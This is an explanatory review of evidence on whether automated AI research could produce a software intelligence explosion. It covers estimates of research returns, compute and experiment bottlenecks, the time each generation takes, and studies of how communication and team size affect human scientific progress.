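Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with computer vision in their analysis for Forethought. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI, measuring research effort by the number of researchers in the field, had estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The values for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common technique for optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard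 type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures omit. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Including them might double r. Software can also gain new abilities, not just become more efficient, and counting that might double r again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But the data come from years when researchers' compute kept growing, and some of the gains may have been possible only because of that growth. They lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. Each adjustment is a judgement, and any of them could be large enough to move r across 1.

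Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also estimated r in 2025, by comparing growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort, with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, give much weaker support for an explosion.

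The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and this idea owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only language papers omits that work, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate. The efficiency figures are also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that software improved steadily.

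Existing estimates of software progress may also be wrong in ways that partly cancel out. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses used figures that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But the same analyses ignored scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method that help more at higher levels of compute. If much of the measured progress came from these, that progress would be harder to repeat with a fixed number of chips.

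### Staff, compute and a lower estimate

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research inputs directly, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In a typical year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient in their use of training compute. To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill inferred how much each contributes to research from OpenAI's budget, assuming that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it adds. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. A more careful calculation raised this to 75%, and they settled on two-thirds as compute's share.

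The continuous growth rates are 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. The weighted growth of the inputs is ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method avoids counting papers, but it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

An even larger correction applies when the number of artificial researchers rises but the number of chips does not. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, labour has a weight of one-third. Doubling the number of artificial researchers then multiplies the effective research input by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, instead of 2. This cuts the returns to a third, so r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

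| Estimate | Measure of research effort | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Numbers of researchers, adjusted by judgement | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | About 0.96 | About 0.3 |

All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1 after the correction. Only the very top of the interval for language models, 3.2, would remain above 1. But the size of the correction depends on how well artificial researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite answers from two versions of the same model. Better software also reduces the computing power many experiments need, so a laboratory might be able to run more of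 them on the same chips.

### How fast the acceleration could be

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to calculate how the pace of progress would change if compute and data were not a constraint. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. After about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold improvement, progress would be ten times faster, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They calculate that reaching this point would take about 17 months.

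This would require AI to do all of the research from the beginning and r to stay about the same throughout. The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, though that limit could be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could improve between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold after full automation, so a 360-fold improvement would be only a small part of what is possible. But r could fall below 1 long before software reached the limit.

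The estimates also concern training efficiency, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends most directly on how efficiently a finished model runs. If the laboratory uses a gain in training efficiency to train a better model, it gets more capable researchers rather than more of them, but the calculation treats these outcomes as equivalent.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is another reason for caution. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and trust the ratio r more than λ or β separately. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and r is unchanged, β is about 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The tenfold speedup then takes about 37 months instead of 17.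 That would still be a dramatic change, but AI companies and governments would have more than twice as long to notice it and respond.

The calculation is also cautious because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden increase in research effort when a million artificial researchers join the laboratory. In one illustration, Forethought supposes that this increase shortens the first doubling to a month. With λ and β unchanged, progress would then become a further ten times faster in less than four months.

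Including Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute reverses the result, leaving a useful burst of progress that isn't self-reinforcing. The effective value of λ falls to about 0.47, well below β, and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. Even if the first doubling took only a month, the fifth would take about four and a half months, so progress would return to its present pace within eight months. By then the laboratory would have made four doublings, which would take a year and a half at today's rate.

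Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the existing records will settle which version is right, and they propose experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of researchers and count the useful improvements each group finds. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would be expensive because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

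## What extra researchers cannot replace

The growth models in the last section measure research effort with a single number, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible for AI research. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The Jones model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

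A few thousand students could probably label data or look for bugs much faster than Radford could alone. But if none of them can do a task, adding more students like them won't get it done. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, and asks separately how many of them AI can do and how cheaply it does them.

### Capability and efficiency

In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of AI research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is AI's research output per unit of compute on those tasks. He compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more artificial researchers. Gains in capability let those researchers do new kinds of work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a draft book chapter on fields from cancer drugs to software design, similarly separates the share of tasks AI performs from its productivity at them.

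Research involves many tasks, all of them necessary, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. The parameter σ describes how much the extra work helps. When σ is 0, it doesn't help at all, and the most neglected task determines the pace of research. The closer σ is to 1, the more it helps. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy.

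Suppose the laboratory had unlimited AI labour. Its human researchers would leave every task that AI could do and concentrate on the rest. Research capacity would still have a ceiling:

maximum research capacity = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and α is capability, measured as the share of tasks AI can do. With σ at 0.61, the exponent 1/(1−σ) is about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, 1 − α is 0.5, and the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times what the humans could achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 366 times.

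The table below shows research capacity in the laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, as a multiple of what the humans could achieve alone. The figures are calculated from Tadepalli's formulas, on the assumption that each artificial researcher is worth one human on the tasks it can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 million artificial researchers | 10 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
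| 90% | 207 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | About 960 | About 7,800 | About 134,000 |

Another nine million artificial researchers add almost nothing to research capacity when AI can do half the tasks, but they multiply it by eight when AI can do 99% of them.

These figures depend heavily on σ. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0, unlimited AI labour would only double research capacity if AI could do half the tasks, and would multiply it by ten if AI could do 90% of them. At 0.83, capacity would grow about 59-fold in the first case and more than 700,000-fold in the second. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit to the increase.

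### Why an explosion needs both

If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns few new tasks, the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly, but the work that only humans can do limits overall progress. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI instead learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the same number of artificial researchers must cover more of the work. Because new ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed workforce eventually makes slower progress.

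Tadepalli therefore calculates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns are how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is the r of the last section, applied to running finished models. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, because the lower one eventually limits the pace.

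| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The percentages come from 200,000 simulations, each of which drew every input at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and in 37% it alone prevented an explosion.

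The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. AI has become more efficient at fixed tasks at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown at 0.86. The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest leaves out scale-dependent improvements, and if it were correct, efficiency returns would be only about 0.1. The same problem made r so uncertain in the last section, and dividing research into tasks doesn't solve it.

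Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then estimates how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

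That conclusion is based on little data. To estimate how common long tasks are, Tadepalli used 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took more than 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months. When he included tasks that took more than an hour, his estimate of how fast AI takes over the remaining work fell by more than half. This would reduce capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

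A more basic problem is that a task can be short and still require unusual ability. An expert might need only a few minutes to see that a research project won't succeed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests. A system with that horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, yet Tadepalli's calculation would count it as able to do all of AI research.

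The model also keeps part of the assumption that Tadepalli set out to remove. Within a single task, it treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done at lower cost. If choosing a research direction is one of the tasks, enough mediocre choices are worth as much as a good one. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human, and that it can't describe full automation because it always leaves some tasks to people.

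### What would raise the ceiling

More copies of the same AI system cannot raise the ceiling. Hiring people can, since doubling the number of human researchers (L) doubles the ceiling, but hiring is slow and expensive. The *Does AI speed up research?* article describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which an AI agent is like an apple-picking robot that picks all the fruit up to a certain height and leaves the rest. A thousand of these robots would clear the low branches sooner but would reach no higher.

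Research effort can still help indirectly by producing AI systems that can do more tasks. These systems' time horizons have kept growing without a complete change of method, so a new method is not obviously necessary. One would become necessary if existing methods stopped improving before AI systems could do some essential task. If that task is finding the new method, people will have to find it themselves.

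This could happen after a promising start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some of the algorithms behind a system. This is the bottleneck that Thorstad described. If AI could improve only the processes that use half of a model's training compute, efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many. If so, AI would be slowest to find the kind of improvement that is missing according to the method claim.

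### Experiments need chips

Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, much of that work consists of running experiments, which need chips, and adding a million researchers would not add any chips. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this is one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of models took the other 10%.

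More labour might make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers could spend longer choosing which experiments to run, design them more carefully and try ideas at a small scale first. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well labour can replace compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

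When the elasticity is above 1, more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion is possible if r is above 1. When it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute, which cut r to a third, corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1.

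To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of their model. In one, researchers need compute of any kind. In the other, researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading AI models, so each experiment requires more compute as those models grow.

| Data | Any research compute | Experiments near the size of leading models |
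|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The versions give different results because they use different prices for what researchers need. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. For example, if compute became ten times cheaper while the leading model needed a thousand times more of it, a full-size test would cost a hundred times as much. Companies still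 spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not replace those tests with labour.

Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divided its compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but its elasticity falls to 0.89 when they measure compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a value below 1 would almost rule out a software explosion.

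Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests cheaper alternatives to a full experiment on human staff. A company could vary the amount of AI labour each team receives, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Learning more from small tests

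In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, better software doesn't solve the problem. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also makes the leading AI model more powerful for the same compute, so a test near the size of that model still uses the same share of the laboratory's chips.

If researchers can predict a full-size result from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. A one-off improvement of this kind speeds up research but doesn't change whether it keeps accelerating. To change that, artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and think further research could plausibly improve the predictions. However, small tests can mislead. The transformer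 helps most at high levels of compute, so small tests could have made it look like a minor improvement.

Extra researchers therefore ease this compute limit only if they find ways to learn more from each unit of compute. A new method could also ease it, if researchers could improve that method through reasoning or tests that need little compute. Otherwise the laboratory needs more chips, and the result would be one of the slower kinds of explosion that depend on hardware.

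### The time each cycle takes

Even with enough ability and chips, the laboratory would have to wait for each new system before that system could help build the next. The equation in the last section leaves out this wait. It treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the artificial researchers better. Ord instead models improvement as a series of steps, each lasting one generation time.

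In the continuous equation, software quality reaches infinity at a definite date if λ is larger than β, but it never does if every generation takes three months. Only a finite number of generations can be completed by any given date, and each brings a finite gain. Progress can still be faster than exponential. If capability starts at 2 on some scale and squares with each generation, it reaches 65,536 after a year, or four generations.

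Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a definite date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and if the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. The table gives examples.

| Generation times | Gain in each generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Capability squares | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
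| 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12/*n*) | Any finite gain | Never infinite |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | The same amount each time | Infinite after 24 months |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | Total gain of about 21% |

Reaching infinite growth in a finite time depends more on shorter cycles than on larger gains. Solomonoff's speed explosion reaches infinity because each cycle takes half as long as the last. Growth can become infinite this way even if each generation adds no more than the one before, but no finite gain is large enough if the cycles stop getting shorter.

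Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first brings one doubling of capability, the second two and the third three. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to one month, while the generation time stays the same. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, but capability doesn't necessarily become infinite in a finite time.

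Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite its own tools in seconds, but this would soon stop helping if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that make today's most advanced chips might take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens generation times, and then to continue exponentially at a fast but steady rate once they can get no shorter. Growth would eventually level off as it approached some limit on AI itself.

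### Why a minimum time doesn't rule out an explosion

An intelligence explosion, as defined here, requires years of progress in months, not infinite capability. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous. The minimum generation time determines how much each generation has to improve on the last. Software progress has recently made training about three times as efficient each year. Ten years at that rate would make it about 59,000 times as efficient. Fitting that progress into one year would require each generation to be nearly 16 times as efficient as the last if generations take three months, or about 2.5 times as efficient if they take one month.

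Training is likely to take up much of that time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if developers have to train every new generation from scratch. Forethought calculated that if the initial training run takes 100 days, an explosion would take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If the initial run takes 30 days, the explosion would take about twice as long as without retraining, and more than seven months. These delays are serious, but an explosion lasting ten months could still produce what would otherwise be years of progress.

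Artificial researchers could shorten the cycle by making training more efficient, but the more the laboratory uses that gain to train a better model, the less time it saves. Chan and colleagues mention that the laboratory could also improve one model repeatedly after its main training. Nobody knows how much improvement this can bring. A method that let a system keep learning without starting again would help more, so the time training takes gives some support to the view that the choice of method matters.

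Larger gains from one cycle of AI self-improvement don't necessarily make the next cycle shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on AI that improves itself, lists the growing resources needed to check improvements among the possible limits on long-term growth.

Some research problems must be solved in order, and there may be a maximum speed of progress that no number of extra researchers can exceed. The Jones model has no such limit. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more always helps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that any such limit adds another condition for an explosion, so historical growth rates alone can't show whether one will occur. As Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested the usual models against growth of a few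 per cent a year. An explosion would be far outside that range.

A small experiment with AI agents shows that working in parallel can be inefficient. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compares one automated laboratory, which wrote 40 papers in sequence, with three that wrote 40 each at the same time. The single laboratory took 50.6 hours, cost $92 and reached a best accuracy of 78.2%. The three laboratories took between 42 and 64 hours, cost about $280 in total and reached 79.8%. They passed performance milestones sooner, but three times as many papers raised the final accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Better coordination might reduce this waste, but steps that depend on earlier results would still have to be done in order.

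## Communication and teamwork among human scientists

Researchers working in parallel waste less effort when each knows what the others are doing. The duplication parameter, λ, may therefore depend on how well they communicate, and small changes in λ matter a lot when the number of researchers grows. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress 3.2 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress is 5 times as fast. For a thousandfold increase, like the one in the laboratory with a million artificial researchers, the speedup is about 32-fold if λ is 0.5 and 126-fold if it is 0.7. A higher λ could also make progress accelerate. If the difficulty parameter, β, is 0.6, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises r from 0.83 to 1.17, past the threshold of 1.

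Faster communication also gets results sooner to the people who can use them. Training has recently become about three times as efficient each year, so a group that hears of new methods a year late needs about three times as much compute to train the same model. Ending the delay would give that group a one-time threefold gain in efficiency.

Communication can also bring together ideas that nobody has combined before. A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 possible pairs, and a field with 200 has 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Economists call growth that comes from combining ideas "recombinant growth". Most pairs are useless, though, and researchers have to test them to find the useful ones, so testing may limit progress long before the combinations run out.

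### The collective brain

Some researchers think that these effects explain most of human invention. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that an innovation doesn't depend on any one genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any one neuron. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus. They attribute innovation to luck, small improvements and the combination of existing ideas, all of which they expect to be more common in a large, well-connected population.

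The theory rests partly on a model that Henrich published in 2004. In this model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find, and most end up less skilled than their teacher. If each learner has a 1% chance of matching or surpassing the teacher, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in a group of 10 learners, 63% in a group of 100, and almost 100% in a group of 1,000. A small group will therefore tend to lose difficult skills over generations, as the Tasmanians did after the sea cut them off, while a large one can keep them and add to them. More accurate teaching also helps. More variety in what people try helps too, because others can copy the rare attempt that succeeds.

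Muthukrishna and Henrich cite several kinds of evidence. Islands in Oceania with more people and more contact with other islands had more numerous and more complex tools. Larger cities produce more patents per person. In laboratory experiments, groups whose members could learn from several people gained more skill over successive generations than groups with fewer people to copy. The evidence from cities is the least convincing, since inventive people may move to large cities for other reasons. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that their historical examples are case studies, and that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions to see how many came from luck or recombination.

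The part of the theory about losing knowledge applies poorly to modern research. A laboratory that keeps its code and papers on a computer will not lose them for lack of apprentices, so a larger staff adds little protection. The argument about combining ideas still applies, and it is the part that supports the research-effort claim.

### Universities that joined a network

BITNET, an early computer network that gave American universities email, mailing lists and file transfer, can be used to measure the effect of faster communication because universities joined it at different times. Three had joined by the end of 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used these dates to study 270 universities and seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991 in *Restructuring Research*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2008. They compared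 how pairs of universities changed after both had joined with how pairs changed when at least one had not.

Once both universities had joined BITNET, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. Collaboration did not change when only one had joined, and it did not rise in the years before both had. This makes it less likely that improving departments happened to join BITNET as they began to collaborate more. But only about one pair of universities in 750 published together in a typical year, so the increase started from a low base.

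The largest gain, 133%, came from pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university, especially when they were close together, like MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers used the network to divide up the work. A top university might win the grant and run the specialised equipment, then send the data to a less wealthy department for analysis. They also suggest that email worked best alongside in-person meetings.

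The study can't show that BITNET increased the total amount of research. The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so if one university published more in them, others had to publish less. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, avoided this problem by counting patents. After universities joined BITNET, inventors connected with them patented substantially more, mostly in new teams and in areas close to science. Corporate inventors without university connections had no such increase. Together, the two studies make a good case that the network increased useful research, though neither found that the gains kept growing by themselves.

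### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War provides evidence of what happens when communication gets worse. The war separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war the Allies prolonged the separation by boycotting scientists from the Central Powers. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies this separation using two worldwide lists of university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

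The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from their own country. They kept citing enemy research from before the war much as usual, so the drop probably happened because they had not seen the newer work, rather than because they refused to cite their enemies.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the other side's best research with scientists who had not. Before the war, American biochemists had relied heavily on German discoveries, while American biologists drew mostly on American and British ones. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell 33% relative to the biologists. For Italian physicists, who had depended on the other side even more, the estimated loss was 55% relative to scientists who used only research from home. Scientists who lost access to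 foreign research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The results held when they allowed for war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

This is stronger evidence than the BITNET studies that communication matters for important discoveries. But it doesn't show that doubling the speed of communication would bring a gain as large as this loss. Scientists can't build on a discovery they never hear of, but hearing of it in a day instead of a month saves them only a month.

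The losses were also concentrated among certain papers and scientists. Losing access to the most cited 1% of papers reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%, so a few results seem to have mattered far more than the rest. The drop in the number of papers published was 5 to 15 times as large for the more productive half of scientists as for the less productive half, partly because they published more to begin with. This doesn't fit well with the strongest version of the collective brain thesis, because although connection matters, it seems to help some researchers much more than others.

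### Groups that share too quickly

Good communication may lead a group to neglect alternatives, because everyone hears at once about the best solution so far and starts improving it. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, using a computer game in which groups of six people tried to develop a remedy for a virus.

Each player had 72 attempts to combine ingredients in threes. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B, and each discovery made further progress on the same path more rewarding. To get past the third ingredient on either path, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

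In some groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every attempt. In others, the players worked in three pairs and occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups did better at first, but they soon settled on one path and on average found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. None of them reached the third ingredient on both paths. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined the two. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path.

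The game was designed to reward variety, so its results don't show how often real research does. Derex and Boyd note that in an earlier experiment, by contrast, better-connected groups did better at a difficult search. In that task, players could jump from any solution to any other, so they could escape a bad choice in one move. Players in the remedy game also learned from one another without effort, whereas small isolated groups in real life may lose skills. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there must be a best level of connection but think human societies are still below it.

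A research laboratory can keep its researchers from all pursuing the same approach by separating some groups for a while and letting them compare results later, though this slows early progress somewhat. If the missing method lies on a path that nobody is exploring, separating groups may work better than adding researchers to the popular path.

### Large teams and disruptive ideas

Several well-known studies suggest that as teams and fields grow, they produce fewer new directions for research. Most of them depend on a measure called the disruption index. It looks at later papers and counts how many cite a given paper without citing its references (*i*), how many cite both (*j*), and how many cite only the references (*k*):

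D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If 60 later papers cite only a given paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Of the papers by a single author, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of those by ten authors. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes, so the reason was not simply that bolder people prefer to work alone. Large teams drew more on recent and popular research, and small teams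 on older and less familiar work. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Researchers in these fields publish much of their work at conferences that the database left out, so the study is least informative about the fields closest to AI.

Later work casts doubt on even the general finding. Larger teams tend to write papers with longer reference lists, and a longer list tends to lower a paper's disruptiveness score, because the score falls whenever a later paper cites one of the references. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) re-examined about 60 million papers and found that larger teams are more disruptive when the number of references is similar. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) had already found that disruptiveness rises with size among teams of eight or more. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*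 (2025), which examines how such results change with the choice of statistical method, described the question as unsettled.

Given these corrections, the 2019 result is no longer a good reason to think that large teams hold back new ideas. Even if the result were right, it would support smaller teams rather than fewer researchers, because a laboratory could divide a million researchers into teams of three.

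### Large fields

A similar worry applies to whole fields, and making teams smaller would not address it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear, readers cannot consider each on its merits, so they rely on work they already know, and authors present their ideas as additions to it. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to spread through the field.

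Citation data are consistent with this account. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers were also less disruptive in larger fields. The last column below is the first multiplied by the third.

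| Papers a year in the field | Papers with D above 0 | Papers in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number of these a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As the number of papers grows, the share of highly disruptive ones falls steeply, but their number still rises. A hundredfold increase in papers brings nearly seven times as many disruptive ones, which matches the Jones model with a λ of about 0.42. The first tenfold increase multiplies the number of disruptive papers by 4.1, and the second by only 1.7. If research effort in general followed this pattern, a very large number of researchers would add much less than a constant λ predicts.

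That conclusion needs caution because some scientists may be splitting their work into more papers, so a field with more papers does not necessarily have more researchers. If papers in larger fields have longer reference lists, the disruption figures also have the weakness that undermined the study of team size. The stable rankings and the concentration of citations are better evidence because they do not depend on the disruption index. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out every other cause. For example, a field might publish more papers because its main ideas have already proved successful.

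They attribute the problem to researchers' limited attention, which more communication does not increase. Sending every researcher every result would make the problem worse unless they also had help choosing what to read.

### Working at a distance

Easy communication lets people who would otherwise never meet work together. Over the past half-century, the average distance between a paper's coauthors has grown from about 100 km to nearly 1,000 km. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 km, the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 28% to 22%. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%.

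Most of this gap disappears when the comparison accounts for field, period, team size and the individual authors. The figures for papers are then 20.4% for teams in one city and 19.5% for remote teams. This difference is small and was measured with an index that has known faults, although Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures, such as whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept.

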